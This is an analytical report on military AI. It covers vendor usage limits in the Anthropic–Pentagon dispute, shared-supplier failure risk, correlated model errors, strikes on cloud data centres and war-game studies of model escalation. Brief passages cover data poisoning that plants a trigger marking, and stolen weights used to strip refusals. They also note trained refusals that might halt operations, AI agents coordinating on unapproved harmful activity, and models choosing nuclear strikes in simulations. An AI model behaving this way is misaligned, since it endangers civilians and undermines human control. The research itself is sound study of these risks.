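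Commanders also know things that a vendor does not, and cannot stop to explain them. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. But if Michael's account is accurate, his alarm was reasonable, because a missile defence crew cannot wait for a company to grant an exception.

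The Pentagon was also worried by an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked the incident to the January raid in Venezuela. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, and nothing suggests that it tried to intervene. A military planner might still wonder whether it would do so in a future operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this operational uncertainty.

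### The case for the firm

A developer knows how its model fails, and armies routinely accept limits based on this kind of knowledge. For example, an air force can follow an engine maker's temperature limit without giving the company authority over military decisions. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare was mostly a technical limit like this one. It was based on a claim about reliability that the Pentagon could test, and the case for it would weaken as models improved.

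The surveillance limit is harder to defend in those terms, because it rests on a view about liberty that engineers are no better placed to judge than anyone else. But it is also the limit the government is least suited to judge alone, since the people it would be watching are the voters who are supposed to control it. Secrecy weakens that control, because citizens cannot object to a surveillance programme they have never heard of. If a company publicly refuses to take part, they at least learn that there is something to ask about.

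In this dispute, a single department acted for the state. An elected government also includes the legislature and the courts, and Congress had not voted for the any-lawful-use term. If Congress set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the case for private limits would be much weaker. Until it does, a vendor's terms may be among the few restrictions that the department cannot change by itself.

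The limits AI companies set can restrain military use only so far. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and its limits did not keep the model out of the Venezuela raid or the targeting of Iran. A company that needs revenue will find some refusals too expensive, and Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, so one firm's refusal checks the military only if its competitors also refuse.

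The democratic argument justifies buying from another vendor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted to do so. The argument does not justify trying to ruin a supplier that refuses, and Anthropic's allies in the safety movement are not the only ones who think so. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticises officials for making "flimsy" allegations that businesses threaten national security. Even Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

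### Lost service and lost safeguards

Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic could not cause this remotely, but a refusal trained into a model could, even if nobody intended it. If an agent coordinating the defence of a convoy declines to pass on a target because the situation resembles autonomous warfare, the crew may lose minutes finding out why. Commanders can reduce this danger by testing for refusals in advance and keeping a second model ready.

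In the Anthropic dispute, however, the government caused the interruptions. The president's order took effect immediately for most agencies. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. The military had to start replacing a model it was using in the war with Iran. A military that depends on one vendor can lose service as easily through a political dispute as through the vendor's objections to how its model is used.

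The opposite danger is that vendors keep supplying the military but weaken their safeguards to avoid Anthropic's fate. A safeguard might be a refusal to help with an unlawful order, or a warning that a model is unfit for a task. A vendor that has seen a competitor lose contracts over a statement about reliability has a reason to keep quiet about the next weakness it finds. The Pentagon would then lose information it needs for its own safety, and soldiers or civilians might be the first to discover the weakness.

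No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used a model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous killing, or that another vendor has hidden a weakness out of fear. But Hegseth's order applies the any-lawful-use term to every vendor. If government lawyers interpret surveillance law more loosely, the contractual limits on all the Pentagon's models could weaken on the same day.

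## How one fault can reach many systems at once

A technical fault, like a shared contract term, can affect many military systems at once. If five commands use the same model, cloud provider or map database, one flaw in it can mislead or disable all five, and none of them can correct the others. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### The arithmetic of shared faults

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers developed a simple way to estimate this danger, the beta-factor model. Suppose that each of n systems fails with probability p, and that a share b of those failures comes from a common cause that takes down every system together. The chance that all of them fail is then about

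bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure. The second is the chance that all n systems happen to fail separately.

Suppose five offices check the same intelligence report with AI, and each misses a certain kind of error 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. If a fifth of each office's failures come from a common cause that makes all five fail together, the chance is about 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, which is 20 million times higher.

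| Share of failures with a common cause (b) | Chance that all five offices miss the error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.02 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 500 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Adding more offices would barely help. With fifty offices and b at 0.2, the chance of a complete failure is still about 1 in 500, because the number of offices, n, appears only in the second term. Cutting b to 0.02 makes a complete failure ten times less likely.

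In practice, b varies. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes on self-driving cars, reports that adding a backup of a different design cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten to a hundred on average. For a pair of systems, that means a b of roughly 0.1 to 0.01. Backups of the same design can do much worse. In the North American blackout of 2003, some backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

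The model covers only single failures and the failure of the whole group, with nothing in between, according to *Common Cause Failure Models*, a guide from the engineering software company PTC. If the five offices vote, three wrong answers are enough for a wrong decision, but the model omits that case. It also treats a crash that everyone notices the same as a wrong label that nobody notices. Engineers estimate b from records of past failures, and no armed force has published such records for its AI. The 1 in 500 figure therefore illustrates how much sharing can matter and is not an estimate for any real command.

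### What military systems share

Offices that use the same model share the most faults. Every copy has the same weights, so a misleading document or bad instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) gives the example of the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

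Offices that use different models can still share an integrator. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, Palantir's software kept collecting the data and displaying the results. If that software gives every model the same outdated record of a building, ChatGPT and Grok may both identify the building as a barracks, and an officer may take their agreement as confirmation. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes this problem in groups of AI agents that vote on a decision. Using different models, or having them debate, does not remove the error when they all rely on the same faulty evidence.

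A faulty update can also reach many systems within minutes. The best-known recent case involved CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside its customers' operating systems. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a routine update that crashed Windows computers, according to its *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* (2024). It corrected the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was still broad because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Market share can therefore be a poor guide to how much damage a supplier could cause.

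CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the failure to a small mismatch. The update made the software check a 21st value when the software had only 20. Earlier tests had missed the problem because they allowed any value in the 21st position. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working, so customers with a mix of systems did not lose everything.

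Armed forces have some protection from a sudden update like this. On classified networks, the military and its cloud providers tested each new version of Claude before they accepted it, though Hegseth's 30-day target leaves less time for testing. But a bad model update might be harder to notice than CrowdStrike's. If a new version began to label water tankers as fuel trucks, the system would keep running, and releasing the version in stages would help only if someone compared its labels with the old ones.

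### Do different vendors' models make the same mistakes?

A buyer with several vendors hopes one model will catch another's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

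In the first collection, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

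Models shared more errors when they came from the same company and when they were more accurate. In the first collection, sharing a developer was associated with about two percentage points more agreement, and a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy with more than five. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. An army will want to buy the most accurate models from each vendor, but those models tend to make similar mistakes.

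Models from different companies may not be independent. Kim and colleagues found one model from Google and another from Writer, a smaller company, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors often train on overlapping public text, build on the same base models and use the same tests.

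Comparing the models with random guessing probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. More accurate models also make fewer errors, so the number of shared errors can fall even as the remaining errors become more alike. The questions came from exams, and the models are now old.

Forecasting is closer to intelligence work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

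Some of that correlation comes from the events themselves, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The models are also several generations old. Still, an analyst who asked all three whether an attack was coming and got similar numbers would have learned much less than from three independent experts.

Decades ago, software engineers hoped that separately written versions of a program would rarely fail on the same input, but an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that such versions can fail together, as *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts. Recent tests with AI-written programs give mixed results. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, one team cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131 by taking a majority vote of three versions. Another found that combining models improved reliability, but by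 less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent.

Choosing models whose answers differ in structure can somewhat reduce the errors they share. Tieman and Markou asked 38 models the same 100 open-ended questions and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since answers with similar structure compress better as a pair. Models whose answers had less structure in common were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests. When the researchers picked groups of five models with less similar answers and took a majority vote, the groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups picked at random.

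A second vendor's value to an army depends on how often both vendors' models are wrong about the same target and whether they make the same mistake. Suppose each model mislabels 200 of 10,000 targets. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about four targets. If instead the second model also mislabels half of the targets the first one gets wrong, both are wrong on 100. If they give the same wrong label on 60 of those, an officer who compares the labels will see a disagreement on the first model's other 140 errors.

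In this example, the second vendor exposes 70% of the first vendor's mistakes, which is well worth paying for. The danger is that on the remaining 60 targets, the officer sees two companies' models agree on a mistake and may check less carefully than with only one model.

A vote that includes weak models can also be less accurate than the best model alone. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, and the models' accuracy ranged from 58% to over 90%. An army that gave the best and worst of these models equal votes could lose some of the best model's accuracy.

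### How an adversary could use a shared supplier

Accidents happen at random, but an enemy can look for the fault that affects the most systems and wait for the best moment to use it.

An attacker may be able to corrupt a model before anyone buys it by planting enough false material where developers collect their training data, an attack known as data poisoning. For instance, a model might learn to treat a particular marking on a truck as proof that the truck carries aid. It could still pass every ordinary test if none of the test images contained that marking. Buying from several vendors offers limited protection, because poisoned material in a shared public collection can reach all their models.

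An attacker could also steal the model's weights. The thief could then run the model privately and try thousands of ways to disguise a launcher until one worked, without the developer seeing any of the attempts. The disguise would probably work against every unit that used the model, and perhaps against other vendors' models, since tricks that fool one model often fool others. The thief could also remove the model's refusals and use it for its own operations.

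An enemy might learn a lot about a military model without stealing its weights. The companies that supply the Pentagon also sell models to the public, so a foreign intelligence officer could open an account and look for weaknesses in the civilian version. The developer might notice and close the account, but it could not cut off someone who had stolen the weights.

Public reporting has not tied any failure of a military model to poisoned data or stolen weights. That is only weak reassurance, because an army that cannot say whether it used AI in a particular strike would struggle to discover that someone had poisoned its model. The third method, cutting off the service, has already been used. Iran did it with drones in 2026, and hackers can attempt it with growing help from frontier models.

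### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In Bahrain, a nearby strike damaged a third. *Clouds of war* (2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

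Cloud companies prepare for local disasters by dividing a region into "availability zones", separate sites that can back each other up. This works if a fire or power cut disables one zone, but a war can disable several at once. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that wartime strikes took out two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time, which broke the standard backup plans.

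Several of the country's largest banks reported outages, as did payment companies and Careem, an app that millions of residents use for rides and food. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) noted at the time that it was unclear whether the damage had directly caused the banks' problems. AWS told customers to move their work to other regions, but local rules barred some hospitals, banks and government agencies from moving their data out of the country.

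Amazon's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS said on 15 September it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. AWS also said most customers in both regions had already moved, using backups where they had them.

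Iranian state media called the sites legitimate targets because the US military used AI that ran on AWS, such as Claude, Tech Policy Press reported. Maven also runs on AWS, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. However, there is no public evidence that US forces used these data centres or were hampered by the strikes. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that US rules normally require cloud contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the data centres hosted any military work.

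The strikes are therefore good evidence of what civilians can lose when they share a supplier with an army, but they reveal almost nothing about what happens when an army loses its AI. Software can keep a bank's records separate from an army's on the same machines, but a drone that hits those machines destroys both sets of records. UNIDIR also warns that military data may be stored in neutral countries. An enemy trying to cut off an army's AI might then attack a country that was not in the war.

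### The case for a few large suppliers

A large supplier can afford defences that a small one cannot. UNIDIR credits the biggest cloud companies with advanced cybersecurity and good plans for natural disasters. They can also move work between continents. RUSI's commentary gives the example of Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services while Russia was attacking it and runs its battlefield management system on the public cloud. A local company with a single data centre in Bahrain would have had nowhere to move its customers.

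Large companies can also repair faults quickly. CrowdStrike corrected its update in 78 minutes, and Microsoft worked with Amazon and Google on the recovery. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% as many Windows computers with CrowdStrike's software were online as before the update. If five small vendors had each made a similar mistake, each would have had to find and fix its own.

The beta-factor model supports this argument up to a point. Suppose an army relies entirely on one excellent supplier that fails 1 time in 1,000, so the army's chance of complete failure is also 1 in 1,000. A second army has five ordinary suppliers, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If a fifth of those failures have a common cause that affects all five suppliers, the second army's chance of complete failure is 1 in 500, and the first army is safer. If the second army could reduce the shared portion to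 2%, its chance would fall to about 1 in 5,000, and five suppliers would be the better choice.

Which army is better off depends on what portion of failures its suppliers share, and nobody has published that figure. Research on models suggests that the portion is substantial for vendors that train similar models on similar data, so adding vendors may achieve little. Separate cloud companies with sites on different continents have fewer causes of failure in common, so a second cloud supplier should help more.

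Size is also less of an advantage in a war. Commercial data centres can be as large as small cities, which makes them hard to hide and very expensive to protect from missiles. UNIDIR points out that their owners did not design them for military threats. A supplier that serves many armies and banks is also a more valuable target than a small one, so its better defences may face more determined attackers.

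Fast repair also depends on someone noticing the fault. CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that their computers had crashed. If a model misidentifies one type of vehicle, its users may not find out until an investigator visits the site of a strike. The supplier could then correct every copy within days, but some forces would already have fired on the wrong vehicles.

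## How AI advice could escalate a crisis between nuclear-armed states

If a model misidentifies vehicles in an ordinary war, people near them may die. In a crisis between nuclear-armed states, the same mistake could also convince a government that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. Long before language models existed, strategists worried about inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through error or misreading without either side intending it.

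In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a training programme appeared on American warning screens as though it were real. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no way to be sure the warning was false, but he reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

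### How a crisis grows by mistake

Escalation often starts with an ambiguous warning. A radar track might be a missile or a research rocket, and a column of trucks might be an exercise or the start of an invasion. An AI system can compare such evidence with more past cases than an operator could remember, but it can also hide the ambiguity. If a summary reads "probable launch preparations" and omits the analyst's reasons for doubt, the official reading it cannot weigh those reasons.

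A president might also have ten minutes or less to decide, because a missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. Software that sorts the data faster could save some of that time. But in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for judgement, and warns that commanders may get lists of options that omit creative solutions. In October 1962, President Kennedy and most of his advisers first leaned towards bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but settled on a blockade after days of argument.

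A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons in a first strike has a reason to use them early. AI that finds mobile launchers in satellite images adds to this fear, even if its owner is looking only for conventional missiles, because some launchers, such as those for China's DF-26, can fire both conventional and nuclear missiles. Kimball also worries that AI-generated targeting plans could direct strikes at nuclear-related sites, and writes that India attacked such infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. The same software could reduce the danger if planners used it to identify and avoid targets near nuclear forces.

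States also communicate through actions, such as moving ships or putting bombers on alert, and their opponents have to guess what those actions mean. A model might recognise an exercise that takes place every spring. But if AI lets an army prepare in hours rather than days, an opponent used to the old pace may take the speed as a sign of attack. If US forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington meant it as a provocation.

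### Where AI is entering nuclear command

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures by which a state detects an attack, orders the use of nuclear weapons and prevents their unauthorized use. In the United States, only the president can order a launch. There is no public evidence that any state has given that authority to an AI system. The known uses of AI come earlier, when people are still working out what is happening and how they could respond.

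Early warning already relies on semi-automated systems to detect and track possible launches, while human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss. Armed forces also use AI in planning, but the extent of its use in nuclear planning is not public.

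Experts disagree about how quickly militaries are adopting AI for nuclear command. Kimball writes that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing" to put AI into conventional and nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Scharre, who helped draft the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, had argued with Depp in 2024 that AI in nuclear command brought both opportunities and risks. They now find some progress in the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but say the department gives higher priority to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

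Their account is more specific than Kimball's and probably closer to the truth for the United States. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a president in a nuclear crisis would also depend on ordinary intelligence analysis. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams points out that AI used in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting can influence how leaders detect threats and judge an adversary's intentions. Even if the Pentagon kept every language model out of its nuclear command system, a president could still base a decision on a model's summary.

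### Could AI prevent false alarms?

Agahi sets out the best case for AI in early warning. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to estimate from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. AI could also check sensor readings for odd patterns that suggest a fault, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

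Most of these are narrow tasks that engineers can test against many recorded launches and sensor faults. Language models asked about an enemy's intentions have no comparable record to learn from.

Even an excellent sensor doesn't settle how leaders should treat an alarm, because that also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, combines the two:

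P(attack, given an alarm) = da / (da + f(1 − a))

Here a is the chance, estimated before any alarm, of an attack that day, d is the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. Suppose d is 99% and f is 1 in 1,000. The table shows how much a government should worry about the same alarm.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
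|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 9% |
| 1 in 100 | about 91% |

Suppose the right starting figure is 1 in 10,000, but leaders accept an intelligence model's estimate of 1 in 100. They will think the alarm is 91% likely to be real when they should think 9%, even though the warning system works as well as before. This kind of error is plausible because all three models in Spiro's forecasting test tended to overestimate how likely events were.

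Better software could eliminate nine out of ten false alarms, cutting the rate to 1 in 10,000 days. That would be a large gain, but it would not make up for a bad assessment of the enemy's intentions. Leaders would also trust the remaining alarms more, and with the exaggerated starting figure they would now be 99% sure of an attack when the right answer was about 50%.

### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed

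On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made such a statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

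The statement is a political commitment, with no inspections or penalties to enforce it. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and advice that lead up to that decision. Scharre and Depp call the statement a valuable first step and say much work remains.

Donald Trump and Xi have since made broader but vaguer commitments. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

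"Involved" is a weaker word than "control", because a person who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds is still involved in the decision. The 2024 wording is narrower and firmer, and it would be a loss if the new understanding quietly replaced it.

All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Kimball complains that these governments have not agreed on what human control means or how to check that a state maintains it.

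### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Nobody can start a nuclear crisis to find out what a model would advise, so researchers have models act out invented ones.

An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to behave safely and follow instructions. Each simulation had eight invented countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios, or 150 in all.

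Each action received a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for non-nuclear violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in that scenario, and about 7% of those by the base version of GPT-4, which had not been fine-tuned. The base version once explained a strike by writing "We have it! Let's use it." The fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons.

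Rivera and colleagues' study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave one war game to both 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The players advised the US president on a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second of two moves, they learned that a new American AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Each model simulated whole teams of six people, in 80 games per set-up.

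The players could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more warlike. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting the AI weapon pick targets automatically.

The simulated discussions may be the more worrying result. The players rarely disagreed, and Lamparth and colleagues describe the tone as a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that everyone on a team was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. Kennedy's advisers changed course during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis because they argued, and one model simulating six advisers did not reproduce that disagreement.

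In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models over much longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers modelled loosely on the Cold War. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

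The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A nuclear-level action also had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the player intended, and the opponent would not know it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. The table shows how often each model reached each level in the 14 times it played a leader (12 against rivals, plus both sides of the game against itself).

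| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the escalation ladder. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

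GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline, and it won 75% of those games. When there was no deadline, it rarely used them and lost every game against another model. An official who tested it only on a slow-moving crisis would have underestimated how likely it was to use nuclear weapons under a deadline.

### Would a model give the same advice in a real crisis?

GPT-5.2 appears in two other recent studies, which makes it possible to compare one model under different rules.

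In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran the study with Scale AI, a company that works on military AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the countries and wording and put each version to each model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models picked a nuclear threat in up to 22% of their answers, but every model, including GPT-5.2, picked nuclear use in less than 2%.

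Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional country in the last round of a strategy game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, its enemy could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The prompt stated that the country's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language.

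GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers in one study, in 64% of its games in another and in nearly every run of a third. The measures are not equivalent, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one when answering a single question. The rules also clearly matter a great deal. Payne rewarded escalation with territory, and Touchent made a nuclear launch the winning move. None of these percentages can be used to estimate how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president.

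There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. A model may recognize that a scenario about a fictional resource called "oranium" is a game and treat it as one. In most of these studies the models made the decisions themselves, whereas a real adviser's influence depends on whether people follow its advice. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools. The models in these studies are now well behind the best available.

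The instability of the models' answers carries over better to military systems. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of their crisis questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Touchent found that telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch rate from 93% to 37%, with the English prompt otherwise unchanged. An army's own version might be calmer or more aggressive than these models, but its buyers should not assume it will stay that way when a deadline appears or someone rewords the question.

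A more useful experiment would give officials a crisis to manage, some with a model's advice and some without, and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for this kind of research, and for human experts to answer the same questions. Without such evidence, it is hard to say whether threatening nuclear force 22% of the time is reckless or normal.

### When commands or enemies share a model

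Concentration could make bad advice worse because several offices within one government might get the same wrong answer from a shared model, and their advice would sound to the president like independent judgements.

Two enemies might also rely on the same model, or on models with similar faults. Suppose a model misreads a certain kind of troop movement as preparation for an attack one time in ten. If the two sides use different models whose errors are independent, both will make the mistake in about one crisis in 100. If they share a model and the fault lies in its training, both could make it in up to one crisis in ten. A false alarm on both sides is more dangerous than on one, because each side's preparations then look to the other like proof of a planned attack. When only one side is alarmed, the other can still wait, telephone and hold its forces back.

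Kim and colleagues found such shared errors on exam questions, but the evidence from crisis simulations is thin and points both ways.

Payne's three games between copies of the same model come closest to testing what happens when enemies share an AI adviser. Claude against Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Gemini against Gemini crossed the nuclear threshold on the first turn and lasted nine turns. GPT-5.2 against itself lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. A shared model could therefore produce a rapid war or a long standoff, depending on the model. But each model played itself only once, and the scenarios differed, which may explain some of the difference in results. In each of their simulations, Rivera and colleagues used the same model for all eight countries, so they had no games between different models for comparison.

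The unstable answers also make it less likely that a shared model would repeat the same misjudgement everywhere. The results from Jensen and colleagues suggest that if five commands asked the same model one crisis question, at least one would often get a different answer. This variation would be useful if the commands compared answers, but dangerous if each asked once and trusted the result. The researchers also used a setting that allowed randomness in each answer, and they shuffled the options every time. An army that wanted predictable software could reduce that randomness, but the model would then repeat the same mistakes more consistently.

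Two enemies would also ask different questions. The models in the same study chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The advice could differ further if the two sides used different languages, although Touchent did not test Chinese or Russian.

Sharing a model could even reduce the danger a little. If each government can query the model that advises its rival, it may predict the rival's moves better and fear surprise less. It could also time its own moves for when the rival's adviser is most likely to recommend backing down. No published experiment seems to have compared otherwise identical crises with shared and separate advisers. Researchers could do this cheaply with Payne's game. Until someone does, the claim that concentration makes nuclear escalation more likely rests mostly on reasoning from other kinds of error.

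### Why a state might automate on purpose

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think some governments might want to hand a nuclear decision to a machine, because an automated threat could be easier to believe. Most of the discussion assumes that no sane government would want to do this.

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz reason that if Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons against NATO countries that came to Estonia's defence, those countries might not believe the threat, since carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. A machine that launched automatically would remove a frightened leader's chance to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz described this situation to British members of parliament and the public, who found the Russian threat more credible and were more willing to give in when it was automated.

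The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, is a partial precedent. The Soviets built it to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed their leaders. If the system detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level officer, so the final step was still left to a person. Some American analysts have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand.

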